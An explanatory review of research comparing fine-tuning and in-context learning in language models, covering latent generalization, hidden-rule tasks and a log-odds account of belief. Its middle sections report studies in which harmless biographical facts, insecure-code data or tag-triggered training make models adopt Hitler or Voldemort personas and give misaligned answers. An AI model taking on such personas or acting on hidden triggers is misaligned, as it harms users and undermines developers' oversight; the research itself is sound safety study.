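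They tested a remedy that resembles remembering a particular event, in which the system retrieved earlier training examples and put them back in the model's context. When retrieval always found the relevant examples, the system generalized better on many of the tasks where learning through weights alone had failed. This supports the idea that the weights' main weakness is in how they store specific information, since the same kind of network can use that information once it is in context. The result doesn't show that a real retrieval system would find the right examples.

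The word "latent" means something different here than in "latent variable". The answer to t′ is latent because it doesn't help with the training task. Knowing the identity of City 50337, by contrast, would help the model predict every distance in the training data.

### Adding inferences to the training data

If a prompted model can draw conclusions that a fine-tuned model misses, a developer can have the prompted model write down those conclusions and then use them as training data. The DeepMind team did this in two ways.

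In one method, they gave a model a single sentence and asked for rephrasings and reversals, with a few examples. From "trillips are taller than zax", it might write that zax are shorter than trillips. In the other, they put the entire training set in the prompt, followed by one document, and asked the model what it could infer from that document together with the rest. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the original data plus these inferences.

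This brought fine-tuning close to prompting on the celebrity reversals. On the nonsense reversals, the syllogisms and many of the tests with gruds and abmes, fine-tuning did better than prompting with the original data. The method adds only information that the dataset already implied, but it makes that information easier to use. Once the model has trained on "zax are shorter than trillips", a question about zax tests recall of a stated fact instead of inference.

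This probably also explains how fine-tuning can outperform the prompt that produced the inferences. A prompted model has to find the relevant facts among many documents and combine them for each question. For the augmented model, most of that work was done in advance, one sentence or document at a time. The comparison is no longer equal in computation, however, because the augmented model benefits from a lot of text written before training. The team adds that fine-tuning may help simply by making the nonsense words more familiar.

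Training on the new text worked less well when the team put several versions of a fact in one document than when it made each sentence a separate example. This is probably because the first version makes the later ones easy to predict, so the model learns little from them.

Lampinen and colleagues point out that this remedy is limited in practice because someone has to decide before training which inferences the model will need. That is easy for reversals, but a large body of text has far more implications than anyone could write down.

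An alternative is to give the trained model extra computation when it answers. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) studies whether this improves generalization, and treats strict reversals as one of the hard cases. According to Summify, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, trained models to recall useful facts in a chain of thought. This helped more with syllogisms than with reversals. A model has difficulty recalling "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" word for word when the name at the start is the missing answer.

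### Hidden rules with matched data

The tests so far mostly concern facts stated outright in the training data. In a smaller experiment, the DeepMind team had the model learn a rule from examples. They invented a mathematical operation similar to taking a derivative but with unusual rules, such as turning bˣ into xᵇ. The model saw expressions with their transformed versions and had to transform new ones, including combinations of functions that were missing from the examples.

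The prompted model did better with few examples, but its score hardly changed as the team added more, while the fine-tuned model kept improving. The rule is a hidden cause of the examples, as a city's identity is a hidden cause of its distances, so prompting can have the advantage in this kind of task too. But the team called the experiment preliminary, and they only scored how closely the model's output matched the correct expression, without asking it to state the rule.

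Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger comparison using hidden rules. They used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a grammar. In one language, each string consists of small blocks of digits, such as "3 1" or "1 2 3", and further rules determine how the blocks can follow one another. The model sees valid strings but no instructions or explanation of the grammar.

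They tested 18 open-weight models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. The training sets ranged from 1 to 1,024 strings, and fine-tuning and prompting used the same strings. They fine-tuned for up to 50 passes and used the best one. For prompting, they also tried repeating the examples up to 16 times, but showing each example once worked best.

Ghosh and colleagues measured learning as the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen valid string a higher probability than a randomly chosen string with one small error. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds of string scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Comparing raw probabilities would have been misleading, because training could make all strings of digits more likely without teaching the model which ones the grammar allows.

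With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples, prompting results varied much more, with averages from 0.59 for Llama 3 models to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. These figures use different amounts of data, but fine-tuning also did better in most models when the number of examples was equal. Prompting came close in three of them, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

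The researchers then changed one to five of the grammar's rules and tested the models on the new languages without further training. The fine-tuned models had learned the original language better, but on the new languages the two methods did about equally well. Neither did well once more than one rule had changed.

Prompting was also more sensitive than fine-tuning to the choice of symbols. When Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar but replaced the digits with tokens that are rare in pretraining data, the prompted model they examined did especially badly. This fits the DeepMind result with nonsense names, and it means that a test with invented words may underestimate what a model can learn from a prompt with ordinary text.

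Ghosh and colleagues argue that many earlier comparisons were unfair. Some studies that favored prompting had fine-tuned for only one to five passes over the data. In their own experiments, the best number of passes varied by model family, with a median of 7.5 for Llama 2 and 37 for Llama 3. Their findings don't fully carry over to ordinary language. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning beat prompting even on unfamiliar kinds of text. They suspect that some models' pretraining data included this public test, and that its "unfamiliar" texts weren't different enough.

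*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with one hidden variable, a number. The model sees pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, each labelled "Baz" or "Rud". On a square grid of these pairs, a straight line separates the two labels, and its angle is the hidden variable. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B the same examples in the same order, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, with up to 200 examples for each label. They then tested it on all 10,000 possible pairs.

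Fine-tuning and prompting reached similar accuracy at similar speeds, but they made different mistakes. With few examples, the prompted model tended to reuse a label whenever one of the two numbers had appeared with it before. It also tended to judge by which number was larger, which corresponds to a line at 45 degrees. Its answers implied too large an angle when the true angle was 30 degrees and too small an angle when it was 60. Fine-tuning also did better at some angles than others, but its bias towards 45 degrees was weaker.

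The order of the examples could mislead the prompted model. When the labels strictly alternated, the model gave every pair it was asked about the label that came next in the pattern, even when the pair's correct label was in the prompt. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect. The flexibility that prompting allows can therefore also lead the model to pick up a pattern unrelated to the hidden variable.

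Fine-tuning reduced the differences between the activations for inputs that shared a label. By the middle layers, the activations had largely split into two opposite groups, one for each label. The prompted model kept more information about each pair. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that this may explain why fine-tuning sometimes generalizes worse from few examples, because it discards information that the training task doesn't need. But they have shown only that the two differences occur together. The effect was weaker with LoRA, so it depends partly on the fine-tuning method.

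Qwen and Gemma models showed the same kinds of bias, but several newer or larger models were less accurate than Llama 3 8B. The two methods' equal accuracy with Llama therefore doesn't establish that they are equally accurate in general.

### Stated facts and hidden values

These findings are compatible with fine-tuned models identifying City 50337 when prompted ones couldn't, probably because the two lines of research test different things. The DeepMind tests mostly require models to infer consequences of stated facts, while Treutlein and colleagues asked models for one value underlying thousands of examples.

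The difference is visible in what training rewards. Fine-tuning on documents d₁, …, dₙ lowers the loss

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P(dᵢ; θ),

which is large when the model finds the documents improbable. If the weights come to represent City 50337 as Paris, the model can predict all of its distances and directions better, so nearly every term for that city can fall. Each document pushes the weights a little in the same direction. But if the weights come to represent who directed "A Journey Through Time", so that the model can get from the film to the name, no sentence that starts with the name becomes easier to predict. Training has no direct reason to produce that ability, however often the sentence appears.

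Lampinen and colleagues hold a compatible view, saying that learning through weights is good at combining many experiences to generalize within a family of related tasks. Their criticism concerns specific facts that are needed later for a sufficiently different task. They acknowledge that fine-tuned models sometimes use training data in surprising ways, but note that the scores are usually low.

Experiments support parts of this explanation. The celebrity dataset shows that training in one direction can leave the other unlearned, and Coda-Forno and colleagues show that the missing direction needs its own training signal. When the data are matched and a hidden rule shapes every example, fine-tuning can do as well as prompting or better. Confavreux and colleagues found that it did as well, and Ghosh and colleagues found that it did better in most of the models they tested. The invented derivatives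 are a partial counterexample, because prompting did better there with few examples.

The repeated training signal may explain why fine-tuned models could name the city, but this is still a conjecture. Ghosh and Confavreux and their colleagues tested only the training task, not whether models could state the rule or use it elsewhere. A direct test would give one model the same hidden value in two forms, stated outright and implied by many documents, and ask the same reflection questions after prompting and after fine-tuning. It would also have to vary the number of documents, because Treutlein and colleagues did not match the amount of data in their comparison, and that could explain some of the difference they found.

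## The view that training and prompting shift the same belief

The first two views treat training and prompting as different ways of learning, each better at some things. On a third view, a model has degrees of belief in the possible hidden explanations for what it reads, and examples in training or in the prompt raise or lower the same beliefs. With enough evidence, either method should lead the model to the same hidden variable.

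Most of the research behind this view is about personas. A persona is a character that a model can speak as, with a name, opinions and a way of talking. It can be a latent variable, like the identity of City 50337. Someone's birthplace, favorite music and daily habits may together identify one person, even if no single fact names them.

### Belief as a sum

Evidence is easy to add up if we measure belief in log-odds. An explanation with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%. Write c for one explanation and c′ for the alternative. If the examples x₁, …, xₙ are independent of one another given the explanation, Bayes' rule becomes

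log [P(c | x₁, …, xₙ) / P(c′ | x₁, …, xₙ)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | c) / P(xᵢ | c′)].

The first term on the right is the prior, the log-odds before any examples. Each example then adds a term that is positive if the example is more probable under c and negative if it is more probable under c′.

In the coin task, one head adds only log(0.8/0.7), or about 0.13, to the log odds of an 80% bias over a 70% bias, and one tail subtracts about 0.41. A flip of the 80% coin adds less than 0.03 on average, so the task takes many flips. A fact about someone's life can provide far more evidence than a flip does.

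In February 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, proposed that fine-tuning and prompting both add to such a sum:

log O(concept | data) = prior + Δ_SFT + Δ_ICL

O is the odds, and the concept is a persona. The prior is what the model starts with after pretraining and any later training by its developer. Δ_SFT is the change due to supervised fine-tuning (training on prompts paired with the desired answers), and Δ_ICL is the change due to examples in the prompt. The researchers write the first term as a probability, but it has to be in log-odds for the sum to make sense.

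Suppose the prior log-odds are −6 and each fact in the prompt adds 1. With no facts, the model's belief in the persona is about 0.2%. Six facts bring the log-odds to 0, or 50%, and ten bring them to 4, or about 98%. The probability follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first, rises steeply around the sixth fact, and then levels off. If fine-tuning had already added 4, the model would start at −2 and need only two facts to reach 50%.

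### The fitted model

Berczi and colleagues did not fit this simple sum to their data. They used a formula from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, in which additional examples count for less and less. For a prompt with N examples, it gives

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the prior, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α is a discount between 0 and 1. When α = 0, the formula reduces to the simple sum. It includes the discount because earlier studies had found that models' predictions improve less than proportionally with the number of examples in the prompt.

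The table compares the simple sum with an invented case where α is 0.5 and γ is about 2.45, chosen so that both reach 50% at six facts.

| Facts in the prompt | Simple sum | With the discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 98% | 85% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 99% |

Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 examples of answers that fit a trait such as narcissism. They also used activation steering, which pushes a model toward a trait by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. Steering adds a term a·m to the formula, where m is the strength of the push and a is how strongly the model responds to it. At steering strengths they had left out when fitting the formula, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual answers. The formula was almost as good at predicting how many examples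 it took before most of the model's answers fit the trait.

This is good evidence that examples in the prompt and a direct change inside the model can add up in log-odds. A close fit to one sigmoid would be much weaker evidence, since many processes produce curves of that shape. But Bigelow and colleagues only considered two explanations at a time, fitted averages over many prompts, and did not test fine-tuning. The Δ_SFT term is Berczi and colleagues' own hypothesis, and when they published it, they still planned to fit one formula to training and prompting together.

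### Harmless facts in training and in prompts

The idea of applying the formula to fine-tuning came from an experiment in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025). They fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life. Each fact was harmless, and none identified him on its own. The model still took on Hitler's identity and answered unrelated questions differently, including questions about ethics. When Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of these facts, it identified as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes over the data and 99% after five.

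Berczi and colleagues then put the facts in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on them. For each number of facts, they asked five questions about identity, such as the model's name and birthplace, and five unrelated ones, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question 20 times in separate conversations. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the other answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

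Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half the time with about six facts and almost always with 15. Its alignment score dropped from about 92 to about 53. The researchers also report a score of 20 to 30 with 32 facts, but they don't say how many facts were used for the score of 53, so the two scores may come from different numbers of facts. On a broader set of 38 questions, many of which have little to do with Hitler's views, the drop was smaller, from about 91 to 74.

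GPT-4.1's identity score leveled off at around 90%, and its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. The formula can't account for this ceiling, because it equates the probability of a matching answer with the model's belief in the persona, which approaches 100% as evidence accumulates. Something other than that belief, perhaps its safety training, must have affected GPT-4.1's answers.

The prompt result has held up well on other personas. In a follow-up with nine personas and thirteen models, Kim, Berczi and Ududec found that the rate at which models adopted a persona's identity rose along a sigmoid as facts were added, passing 50% within 3 to 10 facts. Models produced almost no misaligned answers with harmless personas, even when they fully adopted them, while with harmful personas they expressed the persona's typical views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. The effect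 depends on whom the facts describe, so it is unlikely that the long list of personal facts simply disrupts a model's safety training.

Bad examples can also have similar effects in training and in prompts. In early 2025, a group including Betley and Evans found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, found that narrow examples of bad behavior in a prompt can have the same effect. On the third view, both sets of examples are evidence for a hidden variable, such as an ill-intentioned or reckless author.

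The prompt version is weaker evidence for that view than the biographical facts. When a prompt is full of bad answers, the model may give another one by continuing the pattern, without inferring anything about who would answer that way. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem because their prompts contain no harmful behavior to copy.

### Undoing a persona with contrary examples

If training and prompting add to the same sum, a prompt should be able to subtract what training added. Berczi and colleagues tested this on the GPT-4.1 model they had fine-tuned on facts about Hitler. They filled its prompt with answers a normal assistant would give, such as that it doesn't wear glasses because it has no physical form.

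The contrary examples restored 68% of the alignment lost to fine-tuning when the model had been trained for two passes over the data, but only 14% when it had been trained for five.

The simple sum predicts a difference of this kind. The early model's identity score of 71% corresponds to log-odds of about 0.9, and the late model's 99% to about 4.6. If a set of contrary examples subtracts 4 from both, the log-odds fall to −3.1 and 0.6, so the persona's probability is about 4% in the early model and 64% in the late one. This is only an illustration, because the 68% and 14% refer to alignment scores, which the formula doesn't predict directly.

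The researchers suggest that after enough training, a prompt can no longer shift the model's belief. That goes beyond the formula, in which enough contrary examples would always outweigh the training, although the discount could make the number needed very high. The heavily trained model may instead have become less responsive to prompts in general. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to test how that model responds to examples unrelated to Hitler.

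Four or eight contrary examples made the models from the first two passes more likely to answer as Hitler, not less. The researchers think the question-and-answer format triggered the persona because it resembled the fine-tuning data, until the content of further examples outweighed the format. If the models add up evidence, the format must count as evidence too.

The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4.1 to act as Hitler only when the text had special tags around it. Contrary examples with the tags reduced the tagged persona from 60% to 0%, but examples without the tags raised it to 72%. The researchers conclude that the model keeps two beliefs, one for tagged text and one for untagged text. This explains why untagged examples didn't weaken the tagged persona, but not, obviously, why they would strengthen it. If the team used their usual 100 answers per measurement, some of the 12-point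 rise could be due to chance.

The same thing worked without fine-tuning. When a prompt mixed tagged Hitler facts with untagged answers from a normal assistant, Llama answered as Hitler nearly 100% of the time if the question had tags, and stayed much closer to a normal assistant if it didn't. Swapping the tags reversed the effect. So a model can learn a conditional persona from fine-tuning or from a prompt, which is one of the closer parallels between the two methods.

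### Where prompts had no effect

Betley and colleagues had also fine-tuned models on data about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, and these narrow datasets changed the models' behavior broadly. When Berczi and colleagues put up to 90 examples from each dataset in a prompt, the models' personas essentially did not shift. This result is as important as the success with biographical facts, because it shows training having an effect that prompting did not reproduce.

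According to the researchers, a prompt can only bring out a persona the model already knows well from pretraining. Hitler is such a persona, whereas a list of dishes or birds doesn't point to anyone in particular. Their other results loosely fit this explanation. Prompts about US presidents produced president-related answers 40–60% of the time, and prompts based on the *Terminator* films also worked, though much better on GPT-4.1 than on Llama.

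But fine-tuning on the same data did produce a broad change. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) summarizes the bird result, in which a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds acted as if it were from the 19th century in general. The model must have had some concept of a 19th-century speaker, or been able to form one from bird names, since otherwise fine-tuning should have failed as well.

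A prompt can also evoke a persona that isn't a famous individual. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used prompts with up to 32 biographical questions and answers for ten historical figures and five generic people of past eras. They had the model state a false claim and then challenged the claim. For all 15 personas, the model more often stood by false claims that the persona would have believed than by other false claims on the same topics. So a prompt can evoke the outlook of a period, at least when its facts describe the speaker, which bird names don't do directly.

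This suggests a better explanation than the lack of a known persona. The bird data fit two hypotheses about equally well, a broad one (the speaker is from the 19th century) and a narrow one (the speaker uses old names for birds). P(xᵢ | c) and P(xᵢ | c′) are therefore nearly the same, and each example adds almost nothing to the log-odds. Even after 90 examples, the model would still favor whichever hypothesis it preferred at the start. Varied facts about one life favor the broad hypothesis, because no simple narrow rule predicts a birthplace, a taste in music and a daily routine. Berczi and colleagues make this point about broad personas in general.

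However, the same reasoning should apply to fine-tuning. If the examples don't favor the broad hypothesis, training on them shouldn't either, yet the fine-tuned model acted as if it were in the 19th century even on topics other than birds. Training seems to favor some hypotheses independently of the data, perhaps because one broad change to the weights is easier to learn than a change limited to birds. In that case, training and prompting could affect the same belief and still lead the model to different conclusions from the same data.

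The prompts may also have been too short. Suppose the prior is −6, the discount α is 0.5 and the evidence is weak, with γ at 0.2. The persona's probability would still be under 2% after 90 examples, but it would reach 50% after 900. Over the first 90 examples, the model's belief would shift without visibly affecting its answers. Fine-tuning can go over the data several times, so it may have passed a threshold that the prompts didn't reach. Berczi and colleagues could check this by measuring small changes in the probabilities of particular answers. They also don't say which models they tried on these three datasets, so the comparison with fine-tuning may involve different models.

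Research on smaller networks casts doubt on the idea that a prompt only works for concepts the model already has. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden sources, such as rolls of biased dice. When a sequence came from a source seen in training, the network's internal state was a weighted mixture of the known sources, with weights close to the correct Bayesian beliefs. When the source was new, the network could often still predict well by using statistics of the sequence itself, which it stored in a mostly separate part of its activations. It could do this only if the training sources had been varied enough. Yan and colleagues also found belief-like mixtures in a large language model on Bigelow and colleagues' persona task, but their evidence on new sources comes from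 small networks and artificial data.

A broad change in behavior after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model inferred the hidden variable. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name favorite sports teams from the American South, and another to name teams from coastal states. If the models had inferred a regional identity, the first should have become more conservative and the second more liberal. Instead, both moved away from the original model's political views in similar ways. For example, both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, while the original was nearly certain to say 9. Terry suggests that the models may have just learned to express opinions, or become less coherent.

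### Whether it is the same belief

In this theory, a model's "belief" is about which persona fits the text. A model that answers as Charles Darwin doesn't necessarily come to treat Darwin's errors as true. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate whether it represents a statement as true or false. They scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

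Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in a historical figure's voice raised the probe scores of the figure's false beliefs by only 0.05. Prompting similarly changed what the model said with little change in how it represented the truth. Emergent misalignment had a much larger effect, raising the scores of false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, the misaligned model defended false claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the role-playing model. Probes may track something like plausibility instead of truth, but here their scores agree with how often the models defended false claims. Sturgeon and colleagues didn't test misalignment caused by examples in a prompt, so it's unclear whether the difference is between training and prompting or between role-play and misalignment.

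A reader who tried to reproduce the Hitler experiment found that Llama's responses often included comments on the task, such as that the user seemed to be piecing together someone's profile. The reader had put all the facts into a single message, which may have made the exercise more obvious. Berczi and colleagues had also seen such comments and replied that personas from prompts are "largely role-play". Their early experiments suggested that a fine-tuned model is less aware of playing a character.

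The same team, Berczi, Kim and colleagues, later measured this difference in *Personascope: Measuring how deeply LLMs adopt personas* (June 2026). They gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Lord Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, in several ways. They scored the model from 0 to 1 on two measures, how firmly it claimed to be Voldemort, including under pressure to drop the act, and how far its answers drifted toward harm.

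| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Adoption of the persona | Drift toward harm |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning with trigger tags | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with "You are Lord Voldemort" and nothing else | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System prompt that also asks for answers in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

When asked who it was, the model gave nearly the same answer after either kind of fine-tuning, with 32 examples, or with the full system prompt. The bare-name prompt produced firmer adoption than ordinary fine-tuning but less than half the drift. A single belief that some methods shift further than others can't explain this, however that belief translates into the two scores. The rest of the table is compatible with a single belief, since drift never falls as adoption rises. At a minimum, the model must have separate beliefs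 about who it is and about whether to act on that character's values.

This result covers only one persona on one model, so it doesn't refute the log-odds approach, which could include several beliefs. But it means matching identity scores are poor evidence that training and prompting have had the same effect. Berczi and colleagues also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 barely took on these personas from examples, so the strength of the effect depends a lot on the model.

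### A prompt as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that examples in a prompt have the same effect on a transformer's output as a certain small change to its weights.

In a transformer layer, attention gathers information from the rest of the text, and an ordinary neural network then processes the result, starting by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Let x be the token that the model is processing, A(C, x) the output of attention with the examples C in the prompt, and A(x) the output without them. The rest of the layer receives W·A(C, x) with the examples and W·A(x) without them.

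To get the effect of the examples without including them, one needs a change to the weights, ΔW, such that

(W + ΔW)·A(x) = W·A(C, x).

The smallest change that does this is

ΔW = W·[A(C, x) − A(x)]·A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

Multiplying this by A(x) cancels the denominator and leaves W·[A(C, x) − A(x)], the missing term. The change has rank 1, meaning it is the product of one column of numbers and one row, so it is much simpler than a typical weight matrix. Dherin and colleagues extended the proof to many layers and checked it on a 10-layer transformer, where the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

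The theorem does not imply that fine-tuning on the examples would produce this change. ΔW contains A(x), so it differs for each token the model processes, whereas fine-tuning produces the same weights for every question. The researchers point out that in general no fixed change can reproduce a prompt's effect exactly. They found one that came close across many questions, but only for a one-layer transformer that predicts values of linear functions.

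Dherin and colleagues also compared the weight changes implied by the theorem with real fine-tuning on the same kind of problem. Both reduced the error in similar ways and changed the weights in similar directions. This supports the third view for simple numerical tasks. The theorem offers less support, because it holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network that can't learn anything from its prompt. They also describe the changes as steps of gradient descent, the method that training uses to adjust weights, but acknowledge that any sequence of changes can be written that way.

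A prompt is equivalent to some change in the model's weights whether or not the answer is right. When GPT-3.5 failed to name Paris from its prompt, some change to its weights would have produced the same failure without the prompt. Fine-tuning changed the weights in a different way, and the model then often gave the right answer.

The log-odds formula also allows such differences, since it doesn't require Δ_SFT and Δ_ICL to be equal when the examples are the same. For an ideal reasoner, 200 distances would be overwhelming evidence for Paris, but a model can only use a distance as evidence if it can work out how probable that distance would be for Paris and for other cities.

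## Whether the prompt lacked evidence, computation or a strong enough model

GPT-3.5 did no better than its baseline at naming Paris, even with up to 200 distances to the city in its prompt. The prompt may have held too little evidence. The model had to answer immediately, so it may have had too little computation to combine the examples. It may also have been too weak. Or the researchers may have picked tasks that don't suit prompting, or laid out the prompts badly.

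More documents in the prompt should help if the model had too little evidence, and letting it reason in writing should help if it had too little computation. If the model was too weak, a newer one should succeed with the same prompts, and we could infer little from the 2024 result about the models people use today.

### How much evidence 200 documents contain

The fine-tuned models certainly had more data. The difference was largest in Parity Learning, where all 32,000 training documents were relevant to every question, while the longest prompts had 200.

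In the coin task, we can calculate how many documents are enough. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 or 0.8, and both are equally likely at the start. After n flips, the best rule is to answer 0.8 if the number of heads H reaches some threshold τ, and 0.7 otherwise. The chance of a wrong answer is

½ P(H ≥ τ | 0.7) + ½ P(H < τ | 0.8).

Treutlein and colleagues computed the error numerically, using the best threshold for each n. It falls below 10% at 122 flips and below 5% at 200. No other way of using the flips gives a lower average error, so any learner needs at least this many flips to reach those error rates.

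A rough calculation by hand gives nearly the same result. The share of heads in n flips has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/n), or about 0.458/√n, for one coin and 0.4/√n for the other. For a 10% error, the threshold has to be about 1.28 standard deviations away from each bias. The two distances must add up to the gap between the biases, which is 0.1:

1.28 × (0.458 + 0.4)/√n = 0.1.

This gives n ≈ 121. For a 5% error, 1.645 replaces 1.28, and n ≈ 199.

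The same error formula shows how often an ideal reasoner would be right with the three prompt lengths that the researchers tried.

| How often does the coin land heads? | 10 flips | 100 flips | 200 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or 30% | 90% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 70% or 50% | 74% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 70% or 80% | 65% | 88% | 95% |

So 200 flips are just about enough for the hardest question, and ten are nearly enough to tell which side a coin favors. A lack of evidence might explain why a model confuses 70% with 80%, but not why it can't tell which side the coin favors.

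Parity Learning takes fewer documents because its sums contain no noise. For example, suppose A, B and C each equal 0 or 1, A + B is odd, B + C is odd, and A + B + C is even. Adding C to A + B turns an odd sum into an even one, so C = 1. Since B + C is odd, B = 0, and since A + B is odd, A = 1. The three facts together determine all three variables, although no single fact determines any of them.

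With eight variables, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of values. Each new sum rules out half of the remaining sets unless it follows from earlier sums, so eight sums leave exactly one set if none of them follows from the others. Each document used randomly chosen variables, so a prompt would contain some redundant sums. But 20 random documents would still determine all eight values more than 99% of the time, and the longer prompts had 100 or 200 documents.

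The evidence was also ample in Mixture of Functions. Each document shows one of the two functions applied to three inputs, so with ten documents, only about one prompt in 500 would leave out either function.

An ideal reasoner could therefore have done well on nearly every question. Real models may need far more evidence, but if that was the problem, their scores should have risen as the prompts got longer.

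### What longer prompts changed

GPT-3.5 improved little or not at all as the number of documents rose from 10 to 200. In Functions, it got slightly better at the training task up to 100 documents and then stopped improving, while its scores on the other questions stayed about the same. In Mixture of Functions, longer prompts made it worse. Over the same range, an ideal reasoner's accuracy on the hardest coin question would rise from 65% to 95%, so GPT-3.5 was apparently not using most of the evidence it already had.

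Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the low number of examples did not cause the poor performance. They are probably right, although their data don't rule out that thousands of documents would have improved it. The curves for personas in prompts are also nearly flat before they rise.

Later studies used longer prompts. In *MIR-Bench*, Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models between 4 and 2,048 examples of a hidden function taken from introductory programming exercises, then asked for its output on a new input. Most models stopped improving at 256 examples or fewer, before the examples filled their context windows. *InductionBench* (2025) also reports that extra examples soon stop helping when the hidden rule is complex.

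Yan, Ling and colleagues then checked whether five of the models were using the extra examples at all. They compared prompts full of different examples with prompts of the same length that repeated examples from a set of 16. Four of the models did better with different examples, so they were learning something from the extra ones, while Mistral Large 2 gained almost nothing. The advantage shrank beyond 512 examples, even for models with plenty of room left in their context windows. The researchers attribute this to distraction when a model has to combine too many pieces of information, which fits the interference that the DeepMind team saw in long prompts.

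When models estimate a coin's bias, the problem may be that they give too much weight to the latest flips. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) put up to 100 flips in the prompts of small open-weight models and measured the probability they gave to heads on the next flip. All the models favored heads before seeing any flips. Just three flips improved the predictions a lot, and further flips moved them roughly as Bayes' rule requires. But even after 100 flips, the predictions didn't fully match the coin's true bias.

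The researchers got a better fit by assuming that each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a factor γ. The flips in a prompt then never count for more than 1/(1 − γ) flips in total. The best values of γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across eight models, which puts this limit at about 1.4 to 11 flips. A model that discounts earlier flips this heavily can't reliably tell a coin bias of 70% from one of 80%, no matter how long its prompt is.

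However, Gupta and colleagues estimated the discount factor γ with a coin whose bias switched from 75% to 25% halfway through. Discounting old flips of such a coin makes sense, so the models may discount less when the bias is constant. If they discount as heavily even then, the problem is in how models use a prompt, and adding documents won't fix it.

### Combining the examples in one forward pass

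The three-variable parity puzzle took three steps, and the second and third each used the value found in the step before. A puzzle with eight variables and a random set of sums usually takes more steps. A model that answers immediately must fit all the steps into one forward pass. It can process many documents in parallel, but each layer can only build on what earlier layers have computed, and the number of layers is fixed.

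Fine-tuning updates the weights many times, and each update builds on the previous ones. In Parity Learning, the GPT models trained on 64 documents at a time, so training on 32,000 documents took 500 updates. There were about 790 updates in Locations and 6,000 in Coins. The fine-tuned models therefore had much more computation as well as more data, and the comparison with prompting can't separate their effects.

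If too little computation was what limited prompting, it should do worst on tasks where many steps depend on one another. Parity Learning did have the widest gap between fine-tuning and prompting. The city task also takes several steps, since the model has to combine distances from all over the world, and the researchers had converted about half of them from kilometers to miles.

But this explanation works less well for coins. Estimating a coin's bias mostly takes counting, which a network can do in parallel, and the small models that Gupta and colleagues tested did something close to this without writing out any steps. GPT-3.5 probably failed in Coins for another reason, perhaps because the documents were snippets of Python code in 15 different forms, some of which reported a flip only indirectly, as the success or failure of a bet. Another possible reason is that the questions asked about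 the coin's bias, whereas Gupta and colleagues asked only for the next flip.

If the prompted model lacked computation, it should also do better when it can write out its reasoning. *Connecting the Dots* does not test this but suggests it for future work. Chain of thought could help a lot with parity, because the model could write down each value as it found it and use it in the next step. A current reasoning model should solve eight such equations easily, though no one seems to have published a test with these prompts.

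On other tasks, it's less clear that written reasoning helps. Yan, Ling and colleagues found that most models did worse when told to reason in writing than when told to answer directly, and that the difference grew with the number of examples. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) reports a similar effect and suggests that models often describe the pattern incorrectly, which then leads them to a wrong answer. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied hidden rules in chess, poker, blackjack and dice games. Models trained to reason often did worse than ordinary ones, although giving their reasoning more structure could improve their accuracy.

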